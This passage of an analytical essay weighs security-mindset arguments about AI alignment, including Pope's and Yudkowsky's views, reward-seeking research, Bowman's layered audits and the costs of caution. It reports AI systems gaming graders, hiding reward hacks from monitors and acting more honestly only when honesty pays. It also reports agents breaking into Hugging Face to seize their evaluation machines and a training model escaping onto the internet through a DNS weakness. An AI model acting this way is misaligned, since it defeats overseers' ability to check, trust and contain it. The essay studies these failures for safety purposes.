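|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was to its advantage, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

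On average, a similar trend appeared in trivial choices of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers also tested their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

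These results count against Pope's claim that alignment methods don't wear out. A developer who starts penalising broken promises would see fewer of them, but couldn't tell whether the model had become honest or had learned that honesty now scores well. If the penalty later ended, the model might start breaking promises again. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Similarly, when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks less often but did not hack less.

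### Why a trait spreads

Researchers have begun to explain these changes with mathematics from evolutionary biology. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average level into selection, which depends on how strongly the trait goes with success, and transmission, which covers changes in the trait as it is passed on. With selection alone,

change in the average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

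Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the share that involves reasoning about the grader rises to 23% after one round and, at the same success rates, to 91% after twenty. A modest advantage can therefore make this reasoning dominant without anyone intending it.

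*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a model learning to solve maths problems. It tracked three features of the model's internal activity over 20 training steps. Initially, one was correlated with correct answers, one with wrong answers, and one with neither. The initial correlation was associated with the direction in which a feature changed, but not with the exact size of the change. The experiment supports the account of how selection works, but it doesn't show that bad traits are correlated with reward, because the features were not forms of misbehaviour.

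Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to develop the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for rigging one kind of test works only on that test, while pleasing the grader can increase reward on all of them. Developers often give a model more varied examples when it has learned the wrong lesson, so this fix could make reward-seeking more likely.

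The starting model, which Pope emphasises, also matters in these theories. In the behavioural selection model that Redwood Research describes, the result depends on how likely each pattern of thought was at the start and how strongly training favours it. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for reward-seeking to take over. A good starting point could therefore protect a model through a limited amount of training but fail with more training.

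### Results that favour Pope

Reward-seeking may not be inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This makes it risky to generalise from o3 to every model, although a single attempt on a different model, made during a training course, doesn't refute the o3 result.

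An experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic offers some evidence for each side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, they trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. It did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

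Pope was right that a reward need not become an AI's only goal. But this model's good behaviour depended on whether it classified a situation as graded, and an attacker who knew that could exploit it.

Training can also spread good behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's wellbeing. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone reduced problems such as deception in other areas. The model also became harder to corrupt with hostile prompts or harmful retraining, which resembles the self-protecting disposition Pope hoped for.

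In another study, a team led by Chloe Li had models read documents explaining the reasons for their intended values before learning specific behaviours. One model's average rate of harmful actions in scenarios where it faced shutdown fell from 54% to 7%, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The team didn't test whether the improvement would last through strong reinforcement learning, the stage in which o3 became more reward-seeking.

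Neither study can rule out that some of the improvement came from models guessing what the tests rewarded. Researchers could test this by repeating Højmark's experiment on these models. If good values explain the improvement, it should persist when a model believes the grader prefers the opposite behavior.

### What has dated since 2023

Pope was describing chatbots that mostly answered one message at a time, and his description is no longer a safe guide to AI agents. In July 2026, without any user trying to jailbreak them, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Meinke points out that training had surely never rewarded those particular actions, and thinks the agents arrived at them by pursuing a high score.

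Pope also cited GPT-4's sensible answers about avoiding manipulation as a sign that it had weak preferences against being jailbroken. Such answers are weaker evidence now that some models are known to tailor what they say and do to a grader's apparent wishes. One of Pope's defenders argued in 2023 that almost nobody had demonstrated the feared failures outside toy systems, but researchers have since recorded several in leading models.

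Much of Pope's case doesn't depend on how chatbots behaved in 2023. It is still true that gradient descent is not an adversary, that good people have breaking points, and that neural networks are unlike rockets. Researchers still disagree about what a given failure, including the Hugging Face attack, implies for future systems.

### Two claims under one name

Pope takes security mindset to mean that intuitions from computer security are good predictors of how hard alignment is and which research will help. One critic of this view replied that Schneier meant a habit of thinking, and that his first example, the ant farms, had nothing to do with software. The dispute therefore mixes two claims:

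- Computer security predicts how hard alignment will be.
- Authors should search for flaws in their own safety stories.

Pope gives good reasons to doubt the first, including the poor record of cynics who expected deep learning to fail. Anyone who estimates alignment's odds of success from the history of broken ciphers needs to show that the two fields are alike in the relevant way. The reward-seeking results establish one similarity, since training can favour behaviour that gets past a check, but they don't show how often alignment methods will fail.

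The second claim doesn't depend on whether training an AI resembles defending against an attacker. People check an argument less carefully when they like it, whether it concerns a medical test, politics or an aircraft. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed even though nobody attacked the plane. A sensible parent wonders whether a child is honest only when someone is watching, without trying to prove theorems about the child. Højmark and colleagues asked much the same question about o3.

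Pope himself acts on the second claim. After two readers pressed him on part of his essay, he added a note admitting that he had overstated how little people care about predicting what they see. He could recheck that step in his argument without accepting that alignment resembles cryptography.

### How much searching would Pope's view require?

Pope's view calls for less checking than Yudkowsky's, but still a good deal. Someone who shares Pope's optimism will start out thinking a serious flaw is less likely. They will also expect more false alarms, because a strange result often has several explanations. Both expectations make another check less valuable under the stopping rule in the earlier example, so it makes sense for them to stop checking sooner.

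But Pope's own standard is demanding, because someone has to show that a method works 99% of the time. If every failure were obvious, a developer would need 299 training runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. If a check caught only 70% of failures, the developer would need 427 runs with no detected failures. At the 2.8% detection rate from the earlier example, in which flawed models nearly always recognised the test, the developer would need about 10,700.

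No company can train its largest model hundreds of times just to count failures. Developers can do many runs on small models, but then they need an argument that the results will carry over to large ones. Confidence that a method works 99% of the time therefore depends on an argument that it is safe, and the people proposing it have to check that argument for flaws even if no attacker ever will.

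Yudkowsky's point about optimisation suggests that researchers should look hardest for flaws that training rewards. If the researcher's approval-trained model sometimes muddles dates, and raters don't reward it for doing so, a few hundred typical prompts will give her a fair idea of how often it happens. But if flattering answers score higher than honest ones, the same prompts could mislead her badly, because flattery might be rare when she tests the model and common after another month of training. She should search for it deliberately, and search again whenever she trains the model further.

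## When does demanding more scrutiny stop useful work?

Demanding more scrutiny stops useful work when another check would take more effort than it is likely to save, or when no result would satisfy the people demanding it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in alignment, partly because they start with very different estimates of the odds of success. Yudkowsky makes the case for more scrutiny most forcefully in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

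### A project beyond repair

In the sequel, the philanthropist has invested in a company building drones that will buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. She worries that people could trick the drones into handing over money. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, replies that of course nobody will program the drones to give money to just anyone. He plans to think about security once a prototype works.

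The security professional thinks no advice can save this project. Topaz is picturing drones that work as he intends, and an outside adviser would have to argue him into every inconvenient precaution. She thinks a project this novel needs a cofounder with security mindset. Developing secure drones would also take at least two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less, and she calls that a very optimistic minimum.

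The philanthropist asks whether it would still be valuable to raise the chance of secure drones from 0% to 10%. The professional answers that hard work multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance of success. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

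The table shows what a fivefold improvement in the odds does from different starting points.

| Chance of success before the advice | Chance after it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The advice adds about 80,000 times as much to a project's chance of success if that chance starts at 15% as it does to Topaz's. It also adds little when success is already almost certain. The arithmetic is right, but it justifies giving up only if the starting odds really are terrible.

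For AI, people's starting odds differ widely and can change quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. A safeguard that divided the odds of extinction by five would lower a 45% risk by about 31 percentage points and a 6.5% risk by about five. Even a five-point reduction would justify a great deal of work, so neither of Dalrymple's estimates is at an end of the curve where effort is pointless.

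### How sure can anyone be that a project is hopeless?

One LessWrong commenter asked whether the professional thought she could make a million predictions like this and be wrong only once. She has never met Topaz, and admits that the philanthropist may have misrepresented him. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she has misjudged him and his project really starts at 15%. Its overall chance of success is then about 0.15%, or 1,500 times her figure, and the fivefold improvement raises it to about 0.47%. The gain may still be too small to justify the effort, but it is about 800 times what she calculated. Ord and colleagues used similar reasoning to question claims that a risk is tiny, and it applies equally well to claims that a project has almost no chance of success.

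Another commenter described a medical equipment company that did learn security. It put one of its own development managers in charge of security, paid for his training, and sent him to hacker conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. At a second company that tried this, the security staff grew tired of having no influence and left. These two anecdotes are limited evidence, but they suggest that an organisation can acquire the skill if its leaders want it, and that the professional is right to worry about influence.

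Extreme pessimism can also make people stop listening. The philanthropist says that if the professional is right, she can't win, so perhaps she should assume the professional is wrong. The professional warns that someone who does this repeatedly will soon be planning for an imaginary world. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, said that people reasoned the same way about MIRI after it "essentially declared defeat".

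### Fixing problems as they come

PayPal is an awkward case for Yudkowsky. One of his commenters said that its founders didn't expect to deal with fraud at first, and that the company succeeded largely because it became good at fighting it. A second commenter, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy, thought most companies' lax security was reasonable because they lose only a little to fraud each year and are unlikely to see the hundredfold increase that would put them out of business. Someone replied that many small security holes are a reason to doubt that you understand the system, and so to worry that the losses could grow.

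Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this. His security professional says that if software handles no money, holds no valuable data and can't injure anyone, it is probably better to fix bugs as they appear. She also asks about two possible safeguards, but the company couldn't refund every customer if the drones lost everything they carried in a day, and paper receipts wouldn't reveal a problem before it was too late.

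PayPal handled money, so it fails her first test, but it could evidently notice fraud and survive it while it learned. It is also a single success, and nobody in the discussion counted the payment companies that fraud destroyed. Some AI failures are like PayPal's, because developers can find out that a chatbot flatters its users and retrain it. Others are more like the drones', because an AI that deceives its testers might not be caught until it has done serious harm.

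The professional may also ask for more than security requires. She says designers must make every exposed part robust, along with everything those parts interact with. A commenter offered Qubes as a counterexample. This operating system keeps programs in separate compartments, so its security depends mainly on the software that separates them. Others pointed out that its designers put security first from the start and accepted a slower, less convenient system. Qubes therefore supports her advice to plan for security early, but not her claim that every part must be robust.

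### Critics can be biased too

A critic who always asks for one more proof may be engaging in motivated continuation. One of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky works for an AI safety nonprofit and so has a financial interest in making the problem look as hard as possible. Herd suggests that some people take pride in facing doom, which would bias critics the same way. But AI companies have far more money at stake on the other side, and a motive doesn't show that anyone's argument is wrong.

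Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that Yudkowsky had named a way alignment could turn out to be surprisingly easy. Researchers might find a good enough concept of *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction, that is easy to train into a system. Someone who only wanted the problem to stay unsolved would have little reason to suggest a possible solution.

Critics' past predictions are better evidence than their motives. Pope says the "grizzled old cynics" of machine learning had good theoretical reasons to expect deep learning to fail. Classical theory predicted that very large networks would memorise their training examples and learn nothing general. Theorists began to revise that view only after the networks worked. Yudkowsky once mocked the idea that intelligence would emerge from a network just because it resembled a brain. He later assumed that GANs, a method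 for training image generators, could not have worked on the first try, but their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked in less than a day.

These were mistakes about how hard it is to make AI capable. Pope argues that someone who misjudges machine learning in general will probably misjudge alignment too, which is a fair reason to trust Yudkowsky's forecasts less. But the success of deep learning doesn't show that it is safe. If capable AI is easier to build than the cynics thought, researchers have less time to align it. The cynics also wrongly treated a theoretical objection as final when an experiment could settle the question. But alignment researchers can't yet run such an experiment on an AI far more capable than people.

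### Who wants to be the breaker?

Breaking other people's proposals earns little thanks. One LessWrong user posted alignment ideas hoping someone would point out their flaws, and offered $1,000 to anyone who could change the user's mind. Nobody took up the offer. The user thought this was because whoever solves alignment will be famous, while someone who breaks proposals mostly annoys people. And if people assume most proposals are easy to break, breaking one doesn't show talent.

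The user also suspected that Yudkowsky had tried to make up for the shortage of breakers by making bad proposals embarrassing, so that authors would check their own work. People who can't predict how others will receive an idea may then keep it to themselves. One of Yudkowsky's defenders said that people who try to solve the whole problem after a few minutes or hours of thought usually suggest switching the AI off if it does something scary, or raising it like a child. Another commenter answered that their own ideas took less than five minutes to explain but were much less naive than these, and that they still struggled to get anyone to take them seriously. Critics can reasonably dismiss the naive suggestions quickly, but they should still name the known problem with each idea. The Alignment Research Center did this in its contest, and paid people whose proposals failed in interesting ways.

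Someone else replied that Yudkowsky had built much of his reputation by breaking proposals, and that computer security has leaderboards and rewards for people who find flaws. They suggested offering a reward for breaking each alignment proposal and raising it until somebody succeeded. A large unclaimed reward would suggest that the proposal was sound. But this works only if many people try, and the $1,000 may have gone unclaimed only because nobody tried. Someone also has to judge whether a break counts. As a commenter on the drone dialogue noted, companies already refuse to pay for flaws that the person in charge doesn't think are important.

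Dai's warning against home-made philosophy raised a similar worry. One reader thought "don't roll your own crypto" was good advice for software engineers but bad advice for cryptographers, who would never invent anything new if they believed it. The reader said alignment researchers on LessWrong are more like the cryptographers. Dai answered that the warning was only against deploying ideas before others had reviewed them, not against inventing them.

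That answers the objection, but inventing and deploying are harder to separate in AI, because an AI can act during training, whereas a new cipher has no effect until somebody uses it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 a research model still in training, which OpenAI had designed to work offline, got onto the internet and reached a public chatbot. It did so through a weakness in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Some experiments therefore need to be reviewed before training starts.

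### Doing without an airtight solution

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, two AI safety researchers, argued in 2022 that the search for airtight solutions leads people to neglect useful work. They suggest asking "does this make the current situation better?" rather than whether a method solves every problem. They point out that security professionals try to make attacks not worth attempting and don't expect perfect protection. A system with a 99.9% chance of getting through each year without a catastrophe lasts 1,000 years on average. Raising that chance to 99.99% extends the average to 10,000 years, though the system is still imperfect.

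One objection is that a superintelligent AI would find and exploit any remaining error. Hendrycks and Woodside reply that this assumes an attacker with unlimited ability and a defence that never improves. Large companies pursue profit relentlessly, but they don't generally hire hitmen to kill competitors' leaders, because governments watch them and intervene. Other AI systems could restrain a dangerous one in the same way. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that this would fail against a system far more intelligent than all the others, and that the other systems might collude with the dangerous one.

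They also write, much as Yudkowsky argues with his logistic curve, that when several factors multiply together and one is close to zero, improving the rest makes little difference. So they disagree with him less about the arithmetic than about whether alignment starts near zero. The *Conclusion* of Hendrycks's later textbook, AI Safety Book, says that safety is likely to need continuing effort, unlike a mathematical puzzle that someone can solve once and for all. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve it, and recommends *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection because each one has holes.

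Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman turns this approach into a procedure in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in many ways at once. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release, and look for the cause again if something goes wrong. Bowman expects about half a dozen good safeguards to catch any dangerous misalignment in models around the level of human experts, though no single one would be reliable enough.

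The plan depends on two guesses: that the process will soon produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model will probably be aligned. Bowman admits that the plan largely does without confident, principled arguments for safety. He also recognizes that repeated attempts could select for a model that evades the audits. Developers could plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times if they had excellent versions of all the safeguards, but even a handful of attempts could be too many if they had only two or three.

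An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose 30% of training attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass the audits, and 5% of misaligned models pass too. Developers who retrain until a model passes will need about three attempts on average, and that model has a 90% chance of being aligned. If only 3% of attempts produce an aligned model, they will need about 13 attempts, and the model that passes has only a 38% chance of being aligned. A long run of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. If the developers' corrections teach models to hide the warning signs, more than 5% of misaligned models will pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned will fall further.

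The safeguards could also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or share causes of failure. *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack* describes a paper which concludes that companies' known safety methods all tend to fail at once in some fairly foreseeable situations. Bowman wants teams to test for this by building misaligned models that try to get past every safeguard. He warns that failing to build one that succeeds is only indirect evidence of safety, because there are so many possible misaligned models.

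Part of Bowman's case in 2025 was that developers had not yet failed badly at alignment. That is harder to say after AI agents broke into real systems in July 2026. But monitoring caught OpenAI's stray model within minutes that September, as a bumper is meant to do. Bowman never claimed that the plan would work for AI well beyond human ability. He hopes that by then, trustworthy AI researchers will help find something better.

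### Are researchers avoiding the hard part?

Wentworth thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems. He compares these researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the diamond-in-the-vault problem, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses an easier topic and keeps his funding by producing some small results. Across a whole field, this leaves mostly people who work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

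A third newcomer, Carol, gets as far as asking how to train an honest AI when its sensors might be misleading. She sees no way to begin for a few seconds, so she turns back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards. This resembles motivated stopping, except that Carol stops because the question is discouraging rather than because she likes an answer she has found. Wentworth sees a similar bias in AI companies, whose leaders may adopt whichever theory of alignment lets them keep racing.

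In later reviews of the post, one LessWrong user argued that much of what Wentworth condemns is sensible prioritisation, because it is reasonable to work on problems where progress is possible. Another critic thought Alice might have given up too soon. The known objections to her topic show that a method can fail in the worst case, but they don't rule out a messy combination of partial solutions. The critic also thought people often decide trial and error can't work because "we stopped at the first apparent hurdle."

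The selection effect is plausible, since funders can see results more easily than importance. Wentworth doesn't show how large it is, and says he is taking the claim about the field mostly for granted. The charge against individuals is very hard to disprove. He says that someone who is flinching will always find a rationalisation, so if a researcher explains why her easier problem matters, her explanation seems to confirm the charge.

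Wentworth gave a more helpful answer when a commenter pressed him for details. He said he looks at whether a piece of work will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. He agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Supporters of interpretability can respond to that answer by arguing about how fast their field is moving, rather than by defending themselves against a charge of cowardice.

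### What did caution cost in 2026?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave up some improvements. Mint reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or slacking when a task became difficult, but worse at staying within its instructions and at reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The benefit and the danger may have been closely related, because a model that keeps working on a hard task may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

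OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned. The benefit is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the accidents a shelved model would have caused. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but that the original news report didn't identify them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how far the model fell short. Since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, a better score might not mean the delay produced a safer model.

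After the September escape, OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most powerful models with tools until it had taken further precautions. That was probably still the right decision after a model had got out, but a pause can hold up safety research as well as products. Stopping the evaluations delayed work that could have shown whether the models were safe.

In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Restricting a model to internal use would protect the public from some misuse, but outside critics would find it harder to test, and the company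 could still use it for research that a misaligned model might sabotage. A stricter standard for release could therefore reduce scrutiny of the models that matter most.

### Why short forecasts support opposite conclusions

People who expect very capable AI within a year or two use that forecast to argue both for haste and for stopping. Bowman argues that the time left is better used on safeguards that already exist in some form than on seeking a deep understanding of alignment. He thinks that understanding could take many years, while models that could automate much of AI research may be only a couple of years away. He doesn't expect developers to wait, because they face strong competition and little regulation. Topaz also has a reason to hurry, since he fears that someone worse will build the drones first.

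Others start from the same forecast and conclude that developers should slow down or stop, because otherwise there won't be enough time for the necessary work. Rai reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace. Yudkowsky's professional gives the reasoning for this view when she says that secure systems take longer to build even when the delay would be terrible. If developers need 50% more time to make a two-year project safe, they need three years even if a rival plans to finish in two.

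The forecast alone can't settle this. The argument for haste also depends on imperfect safeguards working fairly well and on rivals carrying on regardless. The argument for stopping depends on current safeguards being inadequate and on enough developers stopping together, because a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Bowman partly agrees, saying that developers should investigate more risks, and more deeply, when they have good reason to think that others aren't taking much greater ones. A critic who demands more checks from a single company should therefore say what its competitors are likely to do in the meantime.

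### Telling useful criticism from obstruction

Useful criticism describes a specific failure. *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* quotes a LessWrong user who would give people credit for breaking a system only after they had demonstrated the break, "ideally in a deployed product or at the very least a toy program." That standard is too strict for systems that don't exist yet. It would have disqualified most of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples, which a builder could answer because they described what the AI would do and why training would reward it. An objection like "It might still be deceptive" doesn't give the builder a specific failure to address.

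It also helps if critics estimate how likely the failure is and what it would take to check, because the stopping rule depends on both numbers. Yudkowsky addresses the second when he treats a demand for evidence that is slow and expensive to gather as a warning sign of motivated continuation, but he doesn't ask critics to state a probability. A critic who gives both numbers can still be wrong, like the professional with her million-to-one estimate, but other people can then see which number to dispute.

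The third sign is that some result would satisfy the critic. None of the people in these disputes proposes this as a general test, but it follows from the rules of probability. If a failed check would make someone more confident that a scheme is flawed, a pass must make them less confident. In the running example, a critic who puts the chance of a flaw at 60%, and would raise it to 100% after a failed adversarial check, must lower it to 31% after a pass. They can still ask for another check, but they can't reasonably dismiss the pass.

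People can fail all of these tests and still be right. A mechanic may have a bad feeling about an aircraft long before finding the leak, and a manager who ignored every vague worry would miss some real dangers. The sensible response is to help the mechanic look for the leak. Likewise, when a colleague tells the researcher with the approval-trained model that her raters "could be fooled", she can ask how. The colleague might say that there is a 40% chance the raters miss security holes in computer code, and that testing this by planting holes in 20 answers would take two days. If they agree beforehand that catching at least 18 would settle the matter, she has a good reason to spend the two days, and her colleague has a reason to stop objecting if the raters catch that many.
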